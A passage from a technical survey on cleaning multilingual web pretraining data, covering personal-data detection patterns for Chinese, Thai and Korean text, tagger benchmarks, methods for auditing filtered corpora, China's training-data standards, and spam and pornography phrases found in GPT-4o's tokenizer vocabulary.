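| US phone numbers | 1,275,862 | 278,332 | 22% |
| US phone numbers with +1 | 172,326 | 28,987 | 17% |

A pipeline using these rules would hide about 278,000 phone numbers but also overwrite about a million other numbers. The rules are still far more precise on phone numbers than WIMBD, the earlier set of patterns that Subramani and colleagues started from, whose precision was close to zero.

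Precision also depends on the kind of text. The published percentages imply that 81 of the 250 sampled numbers with +1 (32%) were real, nearly twice the rate estimated for the whole Pile. The sample covered five kinds of source, from academic papers to dialogue, and the estimate for the whole Pile presumably gives more weight to the kinds with the most matches. Precision may therefore differ for a corpus made only of web pages.

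Recall matters more than precision for privacy, but Subramani and colleagues didn't measure it. Measuring it would mean reading whole documents to find what the patterns had missed. They point out that this would take a large group of annotators, who would then see the private data.

### Masking the detail or dropping the page

A detector with low precision does much less harm if the pipeline masks the matches instead of dropping the page. Mistaking a sensor reading for a phone number then loses ten digits rather than the whole article. If a pipeline dropped pages because of US phone number matches, more than three-quarters of those matches would be wrong.

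Dropping the whole page makes sense when it is mostly personal information, such as a leaked customer list, because masking only the phone numbers would leave hundreds of names and home addresses. A developer could drop a page if matches fill more than, say, a tenth of its text. A limit on the number of matches would be more likely to remove long pages that contain little personal information for their length.

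The developer also has to choose a replacement for the detail. A realistic placeholder, like FineWeb's, keeps the text natural but makes the corpus harder to audit. The FineWeb user seems to have mistaken the placeholder for a real address. A plain mask such as REDACTED is easy to spot, but readers can't tell from it whether two mentions refer to the same person.

Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, avoid this by numbering the placeholders, as in PERSON_1 and PERSON_2. Their program gives each distinct string its own number, so "Andre Kowalczyk" and "Andre" get different numbers even when they refer to the same person. The same would happen in Chinese if an article introduced someone by their full name, 王国庆 (Wang Guoqing), and later called them 老王 ("old Wang").

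### Word boundaries in Chinese and Thai

Chinese mobile numbers have 11 digits. A developer might look for them with `\b\d{11}\b`, where `\b` marks the edge of a word and stops the pattern from matching part of a longer number. This works well in English text.

In Python, the edge of a word is a point with a word character on one side and a different kind of character, or the start or end of the text, on the other. Letters, digits and Chinese characters all count as word characters, so Python finds no edge between a Chinese character and a number directly after it. A pattern that requires an edge before the number therefore misses the number.

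The repair is to forbid only neighbouring digits: `(?<!\d)\d{11}(?!\d)`. The first part means "no digit before" and the last part means "no digit after".

| Text | Meaning | With `\b` | Forbidding neighbouring digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 电话: 13800000000 | Phone: 13800000000 | Finds it | Finds it |
| 请拨打13800000000联系我们 | Please call 13800000000 to contact us | Misses it | Finds it |
| 订单号1380000000012345 | Order number 1380000000012345 | No match | No match |
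| 型号AB13800000000 | Model AB13800000000 | No match | Wrongly matches |

The repaired pattern makes a new mistake in the last row because it matches a number attached to Latin letters. Forbidding those letters too would fix that example, but the pattern would then miss a number written directly after "Tel".

In Thai text, a pattern that uses `\b` can pass one test and still miss other phone numbers. Python treats Thai consonants as word characters, but not tone marks or the vowel signs above and below consonants. The pattern `\b\d{10}\b` misses the number in โทร0800000000 ("tel. 0800000000"), where it follows a consonant, but finds it in ติดต่อที่0800000000 ("contact 0800000000"), where it follows a tone mark.

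Python also has an ASCII setting, under which Chinese and Thai characters don't count as word characters. This makes `\b` work, but `\d` then no longer matches Thai digits or the wide digits common in Chinese and Japanese.

Email patterns can fail by matching too much. In 邮箱wang@example.com联系我们 ("email wang@example.com to contact us"), the simple pattern `\w+@\w+\.\w+` matches the entire string because `\w` matches any word character, including Chinese ones. Masking the match would also delete the Chinese words. The R&R email pattern accepts only Latin letters, digits and certain symbols, so it matches only the address.

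The R&R phone pattern isn't suitable for unspaced text because it requires white space before the number. The pattern for IPv6 addresses, the newer and longer kind of IP address, requires white space or the edge of the text on both sides. If a developer's version of the rule on letters counts only A to Z, it will reject nearly every number that follows ordinary Chinese prose.

### National number formats

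Even with the boundaries fixed, a pattern for one country's numbers rarely works for another's. Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, use one pattern for IP addresses everywhere but write a separate one for each country's identity numbers. The usual formats in three countries with unspaced languages are:

| Country | Mobile number | National identity number |
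|---|---|---|
| China | 11 digits, starting with 13 to 19 | 18 characters, including the birth date; the last is a check digit or X |
| Japan | 11 digits, usually starting with 070, 080 or 090 | 12 digits; the last is a check digit |
| Thailand | 10 digits, starting with 06, 08 or 09 | 13 digits; the last is a check digit |

A Thai mobile number has the same length as a US number, but the R&R rules would reject it because no US area code starts with 0. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues changed the phone rule in their pipeline to suit Thai numbers. A pattern for Thai mobile numbers could look like this:

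`(?<!\d)(?:0|\+66[- ]?)[689]\d[- ]?\d{3}[- ]?\d{4}(?!\d)`

The pattern accepts 0 or the country code +66, then 6, 8 or 9, then eight more digits, with optional hyphens or spaces. Landlines would need their own pattern. The program should first convert Thai digits to ordinary ones, because the 0 in the pattern doesn't match the Thai zero, ๐. The NFKC normalisation described earlier converts wide digits but not Thai ones.

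Check digits can help a program distinguish identity numbers from other numbers of the same length. For a 13-digit Thai identity number, the program multiplies the first 12 digits by 13, 12, 11 and so on down to 2, and adds the results. It divides the sum by 11, subtracts the remainder from 11 and keeps the last digit of the answer, which should match the 13th digit. For 123456789012, the sum is 352, which is exactly 32 × 11, so the remainder is 0 and the check digit is 1. The complete number 1234567890121 therefore passes the check.

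Only one in ten random 13-digit numbers passes this test. That may still be too many, because product barcodes also usually have 13 digits. If a crawl contained 1,000 real identity numbers and 100,000 other 13-digit numbers, the check would raise precision from 1% to only 9%. The pattern also needs nearby context, such as the Thai phrase for "identity number".

### Names without capitals or spaces

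Without capital letters, names are harder to find in Chinese, Japanese and Thai than in English. A program that labels whole words can also find a name only if the segmenter has split the text correctly. These two Chinese sentences start with the same four characters:

| Text | Words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 王国庆祝胜利 | 王国 / 庆祝 / 胜利 | The kingdom celebrates victory |
| 王国庆祝大家新年快乐 | 王国庆 / 祝 / 大家 / 新年 / 快乐 | Wang Guoqing wishes everyone a happy new year |

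If the segmenter splits the second sentence like the first, the name ends in the middle of the word 庆祝 ("celebrate"), and the program can't mark the name. If it splits the first sentence like the second, the program would mask half of "celebrate". Thai has a further problem because many nicknames are everyday words, such as นก ("bird").

Transformer-based taggers label tokens instead of words. They mark each token as the start, inside or end of a name, as a complete name, or as outside any name. A decoder then chooses the highest-scoring valid sequence of labels, so a name can't end before it has started. If each character is one token, the labels for 王国庆祝 in the second sentence should be start, inside, end and outside.

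One token can contain the end of a name and the start of the next word. In an early check, Graehl (2026), in *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, found that only 92% of the items people had marked began and ended on token boundaries. Graehl's tagger therefore includes a small extra model that can move each edge by one character. This raised the score for exact edges from 77.7 to 80.2 on model-labelled text in 35 languages. It made almost no difference on human-labelled text, where the score was already 87.9.

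### Korean patterns in the TIDES project

*Langitudinal Bilingual Dataset for Modeling Multi-Party Social Dynamics* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes TIDES, a collection of transcripts from student project meetings in Korean and English. The researchers first tried to remove personal information from the Korean transcripts by pattern matching and got a false-positive rate of 91%. This probably means that 91% of what the patterns flagged was not personal information, a precision of 9%.

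They replaced the patterns with Qwen3-30B, a language model that they ran on their own machines. It made far fewer mistakes, but they still had to make 375 corrections by hand. Many of the errors came from names that are also everyday words, such as 우리, which can be a given name but usually means "we".

After the model listed the names, a pattern replaced them in the text. The pattern matches a name even if a Korean character comes directly after it, because that character may be a particle, but not if one comes directly before it. It can therefore find 미나 (Mina) in 미나가, where the last character marks the subject, but it would also match the first two characters of 미나리, a leafy vegetable.

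This rule would not work in Chinese, where a name usually has other characters directly on both sides. The language model would also be too slow for a large crawl. The Korean meetings had 48,697 segments of speech, whereas even a filtered web corpus can have tens of millions of pages.

### Patterns and Presidio

Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, is a common alternative to writing patterns by hand. It combines patterns, check-digit tests and context words with a language-processing library called spaCy, which finds names. Yashwant and colleagues compared four designs on 100 invented English résumés containing 900 personal details:

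| Design | Median time per résumé | Details found |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 0.20 ms | 88.9% |
| Presidio, with a few added patterns | 37.59 ms | 100% |
| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 30.23 ms | 100% |
| spaCy's name finder alone, patterns for the rest | 13.48 ms | 100% |

The patterns missed only the names of the 100 people listed as references. All four designs were given each applicant's name in advance and searched for it, which isn't possible on a web crawl. Without the applicants' names, the patterns would have found 600 of the 900 details, or 67%. The perfect scores are also less impressive because the résumés used only five different names for the references. Yashwant and colleagues had to add a list of exceptions because spaCy had tagged "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person.

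Subramani and colleagues consider tools like Presidio too slow for pretraining corpora, but whether they are depends on how much text is left when they run. The résumés average only 523 characters, so a web page might take ten times as long to process. At that rate, 1,000 processor cores would take a little over an hour to run the patterns on the 2.16 billion pages of one Common Crawl snapshot, and about nine days to run Presidio. Nine days might be acceptable for one snapshot, but not for each of a hundred. A tool as fast as Presidio would take less than three hours to process the 25 million Thai pages that remained after Mangosteen's filters, if it had a good Thai model.

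### Multilingual taggers

Graehl compared the new tagger with Presidio and GLiNER2, another published tagger, on human-labelled text in seven languages. Chinese was the only one written without spaces.

| System | F1 | Words per second on a processor | Words per second on a graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graehl's tagger | 88.2 | 675 | 2,744 |
| GLiNER2 | 69.1 | 138 | 1,405 |
| Presidio | 61.4 | not given | not given |

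The lead of Graehl's tagger over GLiNER2 is probably smaller on new text, because its training data included other parts of the collections used for this test. Adding those parts raised its score by about ten points, but made almost no difference on the text that language models had labelled, where it scored 79.9 and GLiNER2 scored 72.9. The test also counts organisations and other items that a web corpus wouldn't normally mask.

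These speeds can't be applied directly to Chinese because Graehl counted words by splitting at spaces. For a language with spaces, the tagger would take about six weeks to process 10 billion words on one graphics chip. Graehl also prompted language models on local machines to do the same job. They processed only 2 to 15 words per second, though running many requests at once should make them faster.

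OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small model that tags eight kinds of personal information, including names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the filter depends on context by adding a clue, such as "my home landline number", before or after each detail. In English, the filter found 92% of phone numbers when the clue came before them, 57% when it came after and 32% when there was no clue. It might therefore miss a phone number in a web page table if the heading is far away. The filter also struggles with deliberately disguised details, finding only 63% of those with unusual spacing.

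### Scores for Chinese and Japanese

De Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on short texts written by language models, about 970 each in Mandarin and Japanese. They also made a set in which a clue comes directly before each personal detail. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the same model on people's names in general text. Rajgarhia and colleagues used 105 texts for mainland China with invented personal details, and required the start and end of each detail to match exactly.

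| System and test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter, Mandarin | 91% | 92% | 92% |
| Privacy Filter, Japanese | 90% | 87% | 88% |
| Privacy Filter, Mandarin with clues | 93% | 79% | 85% |
| Privacy Filter, Japanese with clues | 90% | 76% | 82% |
| Privacy Filter, Chinese names in general text | not given | not given | 14% |
| General name tagger, Chinese | 45% | 23% | 30% |
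| GPT-4o, Chinese | 81% | 55% | 65% |
| Patterns with GPT-4o, Chinese | 65% | 71% | 68% |

Privacy Filter's F1 in Chinese falls from 92% on one test to 14% on another, partly because the tests define the task differently. OpenAI trained it to mark private people, so it may correctly ignore a politician or an actor, but Uppala's test counts every missed name as an error. This difference can't explain the whole drop, because the model scored 40% on English names in the same kind of text. For a web corpus, a tagger that ignores public figures is more useful than one that finds every name, but neither test measures how well Privacy Filter distinguishes public figures from private people.

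The last three rows cover a wider task, with more than 300 kinds of personal information. The general name tagger recognises only broad classes such as people and places, so its low score is expected. Adding patterns and further checks by the same model to GPT-4o raised recall from 55% to 71% but lowered precision from 81% to 65%. The trade-off is probably worthwhile if the pipeline only masks what it finds.

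Names and addresses are the hardest personal details to detect, even in English. Uppala averaged Privacy Filter's F1 scores over several collections and found 78% for email addresses, 76% for phone numbers, 49% for addresses and 40% for names. These results support the usual choice to mask email addresses and phone numbers across the whole corpus and leave names unmasked.

None of these three evaluations covers Thai, Lao, Khmer or Burmese. For these languages, training a small tagger might be better than trusting a ready-made one. Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa on labelled examples, and it outperformed Privacy Filter after about 100 examples in French, German and Spanish and about 500 in English. Uppala scored XLM-RoBERTa more leniently than Privacy Filter, so it may need more examples than this, but a native speaker could still label several hundred in a few days. Graehl estimates that one training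 run costs about $5 once the examples are labelled.

A developer could then use a cascade, running the tagger only on pages where the patterns found something. A page with a private mobile number is more likely than most to include its owner's name and address too. However, the cascade would miss pages that name a private person without giving any contact details.

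## Checking what a filter missed and what it wrongly removed

Someone has to read both kept and removed pages to find out how many bad pages a filter missed and how many good ones it removed, because the number of pages removed doesn't measure either error. The three audits of multilingual corpora below cover only kept pages, so they can't measure how much good text was lost, only how much bad text remains.

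### Sampling both sides

The developer should save the removed pages, or a random sample of them, along with the name of the rule that removed each one. Readers then check one random sample of kept pages and another of removed pages. Suppose that a pornography filter for Thai removes 1 million of 10 million pages, and readers check 300 from each side:

| | Pages | Adult pages in the sample | Estimated adult pages | Estimated good pages |
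|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1,000,000 | 240 of 300 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Kept | 9,000,000 | 6 of 300 | 180,000 | 8,820,000 |

The filter's precision is 80%. Its recall is 800,000 out of 980,000, or 82%, and it has removed about 2.2% of the good pages.

The recall figure is very uncertain because it depends on six pages. Six out of 300 is consistent with a true share of 0.7% to 4.3%, so recall could be anywhere from 67% to 92%, even if the precision were exactly right. Extra reading time should therefore go mostly to the kept pages.

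Each language needs its own sample, and it helps to divide the pages further by source. The results must then be weighted by the size of each source. If a corpus is 90% forum pages and 10% shop pages, and readers find spam on 2% of the forum pages and 20% of the shop pages, the overall share of spam is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. A plain average would give 11%. Removed pages are best grouped by the rule that removed them, because a rule that removes few pages could be wrong every time and still hardly appear in a general sample.

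The people labeling the pages should know the language well and shouldn't know whether the filter kept or removed each page. Having a second person label some of the same pages is useful, because people disagree about what counts as boilerplate or pornography.

### Counting pages and counting text

If 95 ordinary pages have 1,000 characters each and five spam pages have 10,000 each, spam makes up 5% of the pages but 34% of the text. MADLAD-400's Chinese phrase list showed a similar gap, so an audit should report both the share of pages and the share of text.

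One way to estimate the share of text that is bad is to pick random character positions in the corpus and read the page around each one. A page ten times as long is ten times as likely to be picked, so the share of bad pages in this sample estimates the share of bad text in the corpus. Readers can also judge only the passage around the chosen character, which works better when a good article has pornographic comments below it.

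### What it means to find nothing

If a share p of the pages is pornographic, the probability that n random pages include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest share that is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with finding nothing:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Pages read, none pornographic | Largest plausible share |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
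| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For all but the smallest samples, p is very close to 3 ÷ n. Reading 20 pages is enough to detect a severe problem. If 17% of the pages are pornographic, a sample of 20 has a 98% chance of including at least one, but the chance falls to 33% if only 2% are.

A developer can find examples of a rare problem faster by reading the pages that a classifier scores as most suspicious, but this can't set an upper limit on the total. Suppose that readers find pornography on 60 of 300 pages sampled from the most suspicious 100,000, and on none of 300 sampled from the other 9.9 million. The first group contains about 20,000 adult pages, but the second could still contain nearly 100,000.

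### An audit of single sentences

The best-known audit is *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021). Fifty-one volunteers, who between them knew about 70 languages, checked five multilingual datasets. Three consist of translated sentence pairs, and the other two, mC4 and OSCAR, contain ordinary web text.

For each language they took up to 100 random lines, and one reader labelled each line. In mC4 and OSCAR, a line could be a correct sentence, a correct but very short phrase, correct boilerplate, text in the wrong language, or not language at all. Readers also flagged pornography separately. The results for mC4 depend heavily on how the languages are averaged:

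| | Every language counts equally | Languages weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, including short phrases and boilerplate | 72.4% | 92.7% |
| Wrong language | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Not language | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| Pornographic | 0.36% | 0.08% |

The 11% and 16% figures that IT5's developers cited against mC4 come from the first column, which averages across the 48 audited languages, many of them small. A sentence drawn at random from all of mC4 would be much less likely to have either fault, since more than a third of the sentences are English.

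The languages written without spaces did well in the mC4 audit. Readers labelled 99% of the Japanese sentences as correct, 93% of the Khmer and 92% of the Chinese, compared with 94% for English, 80% for Hindi and 40% for Marathi. They flagged one Japanese sentence as pornographic and none in Chinese or Khmer. The audit didn't include Thai, Lao or Burmese.

These labels accept too much unwanted text to be a good test of a filter. A fluent casino advertisement or cookie notice counts as a correct sentence. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend that future audits add a label for text that is in the right language but unnatural. They also split mC4 into sentences and removed duplicates before sampling, so a slogan that appears on 10,000 pages was no more likely to be selected than a sentence that appears once. This makes the corpus look cleaner than it is when repeated text is counted.

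Some of the readers didn't know the language, so Kreutzer and colleagues measured how often non-speakers agreed with speakers. The two groups agreed on 98% of the labels for OSCAR. For one of the translated datasets, they agreed on 66%, or 79% if they only had to decide whether a pair was correct. Judging a translation is harder than recognising garbage, which probably explains most of the difference. Checking for pornography is also harder than recognising garbage, because the reader has to understand the text.

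### Two audits of whole pages

For the MADLAD-400 audit, Kudugunta and colleagues followed this example but judged whole documents, 20 for each language. Two researchers read nearly 10,000 documents between them, dividing the languages partly by which scripts they could read. They noted boilerplate in 15 languages and pornography in 10.

The figure of 10 is almost certainly too low. Readers who don't know Lao or Khmer might recognise a spam page from brand names in Latin letters, but they could easily miss a pornographic story. Even if a sample of 20 contains no problem documents, their true share could be as high as 14%. However, the researchers read the documents before applying the last filters, so some of these complaints may no longer be true of the finished corpus. The check worked well for deciding what to fix or discard, which was its purpose. It led the researchers to create the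 Chinese phrase list, repair Burmese encoding and drop 79 languages.

In *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) had native or fluent readers of 22 languages check samples of their corpus, HPLT v2, which combines pages from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, another public archive of the web. For each language, they usually took 200 documents from the cleaned corpus, 50 each from the older and newer crawls of each archive. The readers, who didn't know which crawl a document came from, marked whether most of it was in the wrong language, whether most of it looked unnatural, and whether it looked pornographic.

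| Language | Pornographic | Unnatural | 95% range for unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asturian | 0% | 28% | 22–35% |
| Chinese | 0% | 25% | 18–31% |
| Persian | 0% | 25% | 18–31% |
| Russian | 2% | 18% | 15–21% |
| English | 1% | 13% | 8–18% |
| Turkish | 6% | 10% | 5–14% |
| Hindi | 2% | 2% | not given |

Pornography made up 0 to 2% of the sample in every language except Turkish. The unnatural documents were mostly lists of goods and services, advertisements, menus and other boilerplate, and leftover Wikipedia markup. Their share averaged about 9% across the 21 languages other than Chinese.

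Finding no pornography in 200 Chinese documents suggests that the true share is below about 1.5%. But the readers saw only the first 500 characters and 500 from the middle of documents over 1,000 characters, so they could have missed pornography elsewhere. The corpus had also been filtered with the UT1 address list, so the result is weak evidence about a Chinese crawl without that step.

The 25% could be too high or too low for the corpus as a whole. Burchell and colleagues found that their pipeline had wrongly replaced Chinese punctuation with Latin marks, which might have made some good pages look unnatural and pushed the figure up. The figure could be too low because of how the documents were sampled. Across all languages combined, documents from newer Common Crawl snapshots were about half as likely to be unnatural as the rest. Most of the Chinese text comes from the Internet Archive,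 so Chinese benefits less from these cleaner snapshots than most languages do, but a sample with equal numbers from each group of crawls doesn't reflect this.

Burchell and colleagues also counted the most frequent phrases in each language and found a lot of boilerplate, such as "read more" and "edit source". Some phrases seemed to come from betting and download sites. Counting phrases takes little effort to add to reading and covers the whole corpus, though in Chinese or Thai the program needs a segmenter or has to count runs of characters. They took the absence of pornographic sites among the most common domains as a sign that their filter worked, but this is weaker evidence because many small sites missing from the address list could still be in the corpus.

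### Whether unspaced languages are worse off

The three audits measured different things, so their percentages can't be put side by side:

| | Kreutzer and colleagues, mC4 | Kudugunta and colleagues | Burchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they judged | Single sentences | Whole documents | Documents, in part if long |
| Sample per language | About 100 | 20 | Usually 200 |
| Languages | 48 | 498 | 22 |
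| Readers | Speakers and non-speakers | Mostly non-speakers | Native or fluent |
| Stage | Finished corpus | Before the last filters | Finished corpus |
| Result | Share with each label | Notes on problems | Share with each fault |

In audits of Chinese text, 92% of sentences in mC4 were judged correct and 25% of documents in HPLT v2 were judged unnatural. These are different corpora, but both figures could be true of the same one because the first counts sentences and the second counts documents. A page that lists 50 products in short grammatical sentences would count as 50 correct sentences in the first audit and one unnatural document in the second.

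In the HPLT audit, Chinese text was clearly dirtier than the average across languages. Persian and Asturian, which are written with spaces, scored about the same or worse, so the result doesn't show that missing spaces are the cause. Chinese is also the only unspaced language in that audit, and the readers who checked it may have been stricter than those who checked other languages. In mC4, the Chinese, Japanese and Khmer samples scored well above the 72% average, though many small languages with badly mislabelled text bring that average down. The MADLAD-400 audit didn't measure rates. Together, the audits don't establish that unspaced languages have more residual contamination, and they provide no rates for Thai, Lao or Burmese web pages.

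More importantly, none of the three audits looked at removed pages. If a rule splits Thai at spaces and deletes most of the good articles, the remaining corpus could still do well in such an audit. HPLT v2 may have this problem. Its pipeline drops documents whose segments (roughly, lines) average fewer than five words. Chinese, Japanese and Korean have a separate limit of 10 characters, but Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese don't. If the program counts words by splitting at spaces, it will discard well-written Thai articles that have few spaces. Burchell and colleagues also extracted fewer translated sentence pairs in Japanese and Korean than they expected, and suspect that poor tools for splitting sentences and words are part of the reason.

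Developers would probably learn more from studying the Thai or Chinese pages that filters removed, as Dodge and colleagues did with pages removed by C4's word list, than from another audit of the pages that were kept.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can audit a filter only if the developer publishes enough about it. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and their datasets, starting with 47 reports on models from public leaderboards and following references to others. They sorted the reports' descriptions of how developers had removed harmful text into eight approaches. These include blocklists of web addresses, word lists and toxicity classifiers, but also general statements that the developer had applied its own safety policy.

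They list ten models whose reports don't mention any such filtering, including Claude, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and Mixtral. The list overstates the problem a little. Two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, are fine-tuned versions of other developers' models, so their own developers didn't choose the pretraining text. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 also does briefly describe using classifiers and word lists to reduce erotic text.

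In their review, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers published more about their filters a few years ago, when C4 came out in both filtered and unfiltered versions. More recent reports tend to be vague. The one for Google's Gemma mentions heuristics and classifiers but gives no word list, threshold or error rate. The review includes no models released after 2024 and none built mainly for Chinese, Japanese or Thai.

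When a filter is public, other people can test it. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on English pages from Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, each would remove. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. A filter that keeps pages resembling Wikipedia removed more of the mentions of Western men (15.1%) than of Western women (12.7%).

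The test needs no human readers, so it is easy to repeat, but it can't show which removals were mistakes. Some of the women may be adult performers, and the pages that mention them may be pornographic. Repeating the test in Chinese would also require finding names reliably, which is difficult without spaces or capitals.

### China's limits for training data

China has set numerical limits for companies that offer generative AI to the public. In 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document called *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. Under that document, a developer shouldn't collect text from a source if more than 5% of it is unlawful or harmful. The developer also has to check the training data in two ways:

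- People read at least 4,000 random items, of which at least 96% must pass.
- Keyword lists and classifiers check a random sample of at least 10% of the data, of which at least 98% must pass.

The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. A company that has to comply should use the limits in that standard instead of the 2024 figures.

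A sample of 4,000 is 20 times the size of HPLT's sample for one language, and it can measure a failure rate of 4% to within about 0.6 percentage points. But 4% is a lenient limit for pornography, since it allows 160 of the 4,000 items to fail. The categories also include political content, such as calls to overthrow the state, so the pass rate doesn't measure pornography alone. And because the sample covers the training data as a whole, it could miss a small source that is much worse than average.

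If a developer has already removed every page that contains a listed word, a keyword check with the same list will find nothing, even if a lot of unlisted slang remains. Good data can also fail the check because of accidental substring matches. A developer would learn more by checking with a list or classifier that wasn't used for the filtering.

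## What model vocabularies reveal about leftover spam

OpenAI doesn't publish the text it trains its models on, so outsiders can't read a sample to audit it. It does publish its tokenizers, which customers use to count the tokens they pay for. Each tokenizer has a vocabulary, the full list of tokens it can produce, which a program built from strings that were common in some body of text. If a casino's slogan is on the list, that text must have contained it many times.

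### Byte-pair encoding

OpenAI's tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary like this:

1. It splits the sample text into pieces, usually at spaces and punctuation.
2. It counts every pair of neighbouring units inside the pieces. At first, the units are single bytes.
3. It joins the most frequent pair into a new token and gives the token the next free number.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary is full.

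Suppose that the sample has eight lines. Five are 免费毛片 ("free porn films"), two are 免费停车 ("free parking") and one is 毛片 ("porn films"). A Chinese character takes three bytes, but the example is easier to follow if it starts from whole characters:

| Round | Most frequent pair | Times it occurs | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 免 + 费 | 7 | 免费 |
| 2 | 毛 + 片 | 6 | 毛片 |
| 3 | 免费 + 毛片 | 5 | 免费毛片 |

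After three rounds the whole advert is a single token, while 停车 ("parking") still takes two.

The same eight lines in English give a different result. Step 1 puts "free", "porn" and "films" in separate pieces, so the program never counts "free" and "porn" as a pair. The advert stays at least three tokens long however often it occurs, and those tokens are ordinary words. So a clean-looking English vocabulary is poor evidence that the English text was clean.

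Spam pages in Chinese often consist of short phrases with spaces between them. Because the spaces separate each phrase from the surrounding text, BPE can easily turn it into a token. Ordinary prose varies much more, so long strings seldom repeat exactly.

### The phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with a new vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, meant to handle languages other than English more efficiently. The next day Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, listed its 100 longest Chinese tokens. According to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), only three were common enough for everyday conversation, and the rest came from gambling or pornography. A follow-up article, quoted in Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem*, puts the number from spam sites at more than 90.

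The longest token means "free Japanese porn video to watch" and has 10.5 characters by the magazine's count. The half is presumably a leading space, which would fit a phrase from a list of keywords. MADLAD-400's list of Chinese phrases includes one with the same meaning, so a similar filter would probably have removed many of the pages the token came from.

Some of the spam may have come from respectable sites. Spammers insert adverts into other people's pages so that search engines will index the adverts, and MIT Technology Review found a Chinese porn site listed on a search page of the US National Institutes of Health. The porn site's name appears in at least five of GPT-4o's tokens. Address blocklists can't do much about this kind of spam, because they wouldn't include sites like the National Institutes of Health.

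Deedy Das, an investor who used to work on Google Search, looked at the longest Hindi and Bengali tokens and found words like "university" and "Prime Minister" instead of spam. Das thinks spammers are less interested in those languages. That may be right, but Hindi and Bengali also put spaces between words, so a spam phrase of several words couldn't have become a token anyway. One user reported similar trouble in Korean, which also uses spaces, but where the name of a betting site can still be a single token.

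### Counting the polluted tokens

In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the vocabulary more systematically. They call a Chinese token polluted if its content is undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese. Six researchers with doctorates in fields including linguistics and sociology wrote the definition, and 12 native speakers labelled the tokens.

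A token's literal meaning often isn't enough to classify it. For example, 青青草 means "green grass" but is also the name of a pornographic app. When the readers were unsure, they searched Google for the exact phrase. If at least three of the first five results were pornography or gambling, they labelled the token accordingly.

They found 773 polluted tokens among those with more than two Chinese characters:

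| Kind | Tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 459 | 天天中彩票, "win the lottery every day" |
| Adult content | 219 | 青青草, "green grass" |
| Online video | 47 | 在线观看, "watch online" |
| Anomalous | 34 | 给主人留下些什么吧, "leave something for the owner" |
| Online games | 14 | 传奇私服, an unauthorised game server |

The paper gives these 773 tokens as 46.6% of the long Chinese tokens, which implies a total of about 1,660. A screenshot of the labelling tool shows only 923 tokens with three or more characters, which would make the share 84%. The abstract gives more than 23% for pornography and gambling alone, but this looks like the share of all five kinds (912 of 3,920) in a larger set of labelled tokens that probably includes two-character ones. The count of 773 is therefore safer to cite than any of the percentages.

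To check other vocabularies, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Chinese language model to label a token with the help of the first ten search results for it. The totals in the second column below follow from their counts and percentages:

| Vocabulary | Long Chinese tokens, about | Adult | Gambling | All polluted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,660 | 219 | 459 | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 7,000 | 8 | 0 | 118 | 1.68% |
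| Qwen2 to Qwen3 | 4,800 | 1 | 13 | 48 | 1.00% |
| GLM4 | 7,600 | 4 | 2 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10,000 | 6 | 0 | 17 | 0.17% |
| Llama 3 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 5.77% |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1,250 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.08% |
| GPT-4 | not given | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The true numbers for the other developers are probably even lower, because the labelling model flagged ordinary phrases. DeepSeek's "adult" tokens include the Chinese for "sex life" and "sexual disease", and some of GLM4's "anomalous" tokens are instructions for heating oil in a wok. GPT-4o's numbers exceed the others by far too much for labelling mistakes to explain.

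GPT-4's zero is weak evidence of clean text, because its vocabulary had little room for Chinese phrases of any kind. Meta made Llama 3's vocabulary by adding 28,000 tokens to an existing set of 100,000 that GPT-4 also uses. The result has only about 100 long Chinese tokens, so GPT-4 can't have more than that. Alibaba built Qwen's vocabulary by adding commonly used Chinese characters and words to GPT-4's. Choosing words that are common in ordinary Chinese can keep spam out of a vocabulary without removing any from the corpus, so a clean vocabulary doesn't always mean clean text.

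### Explaining and repeating the tokens

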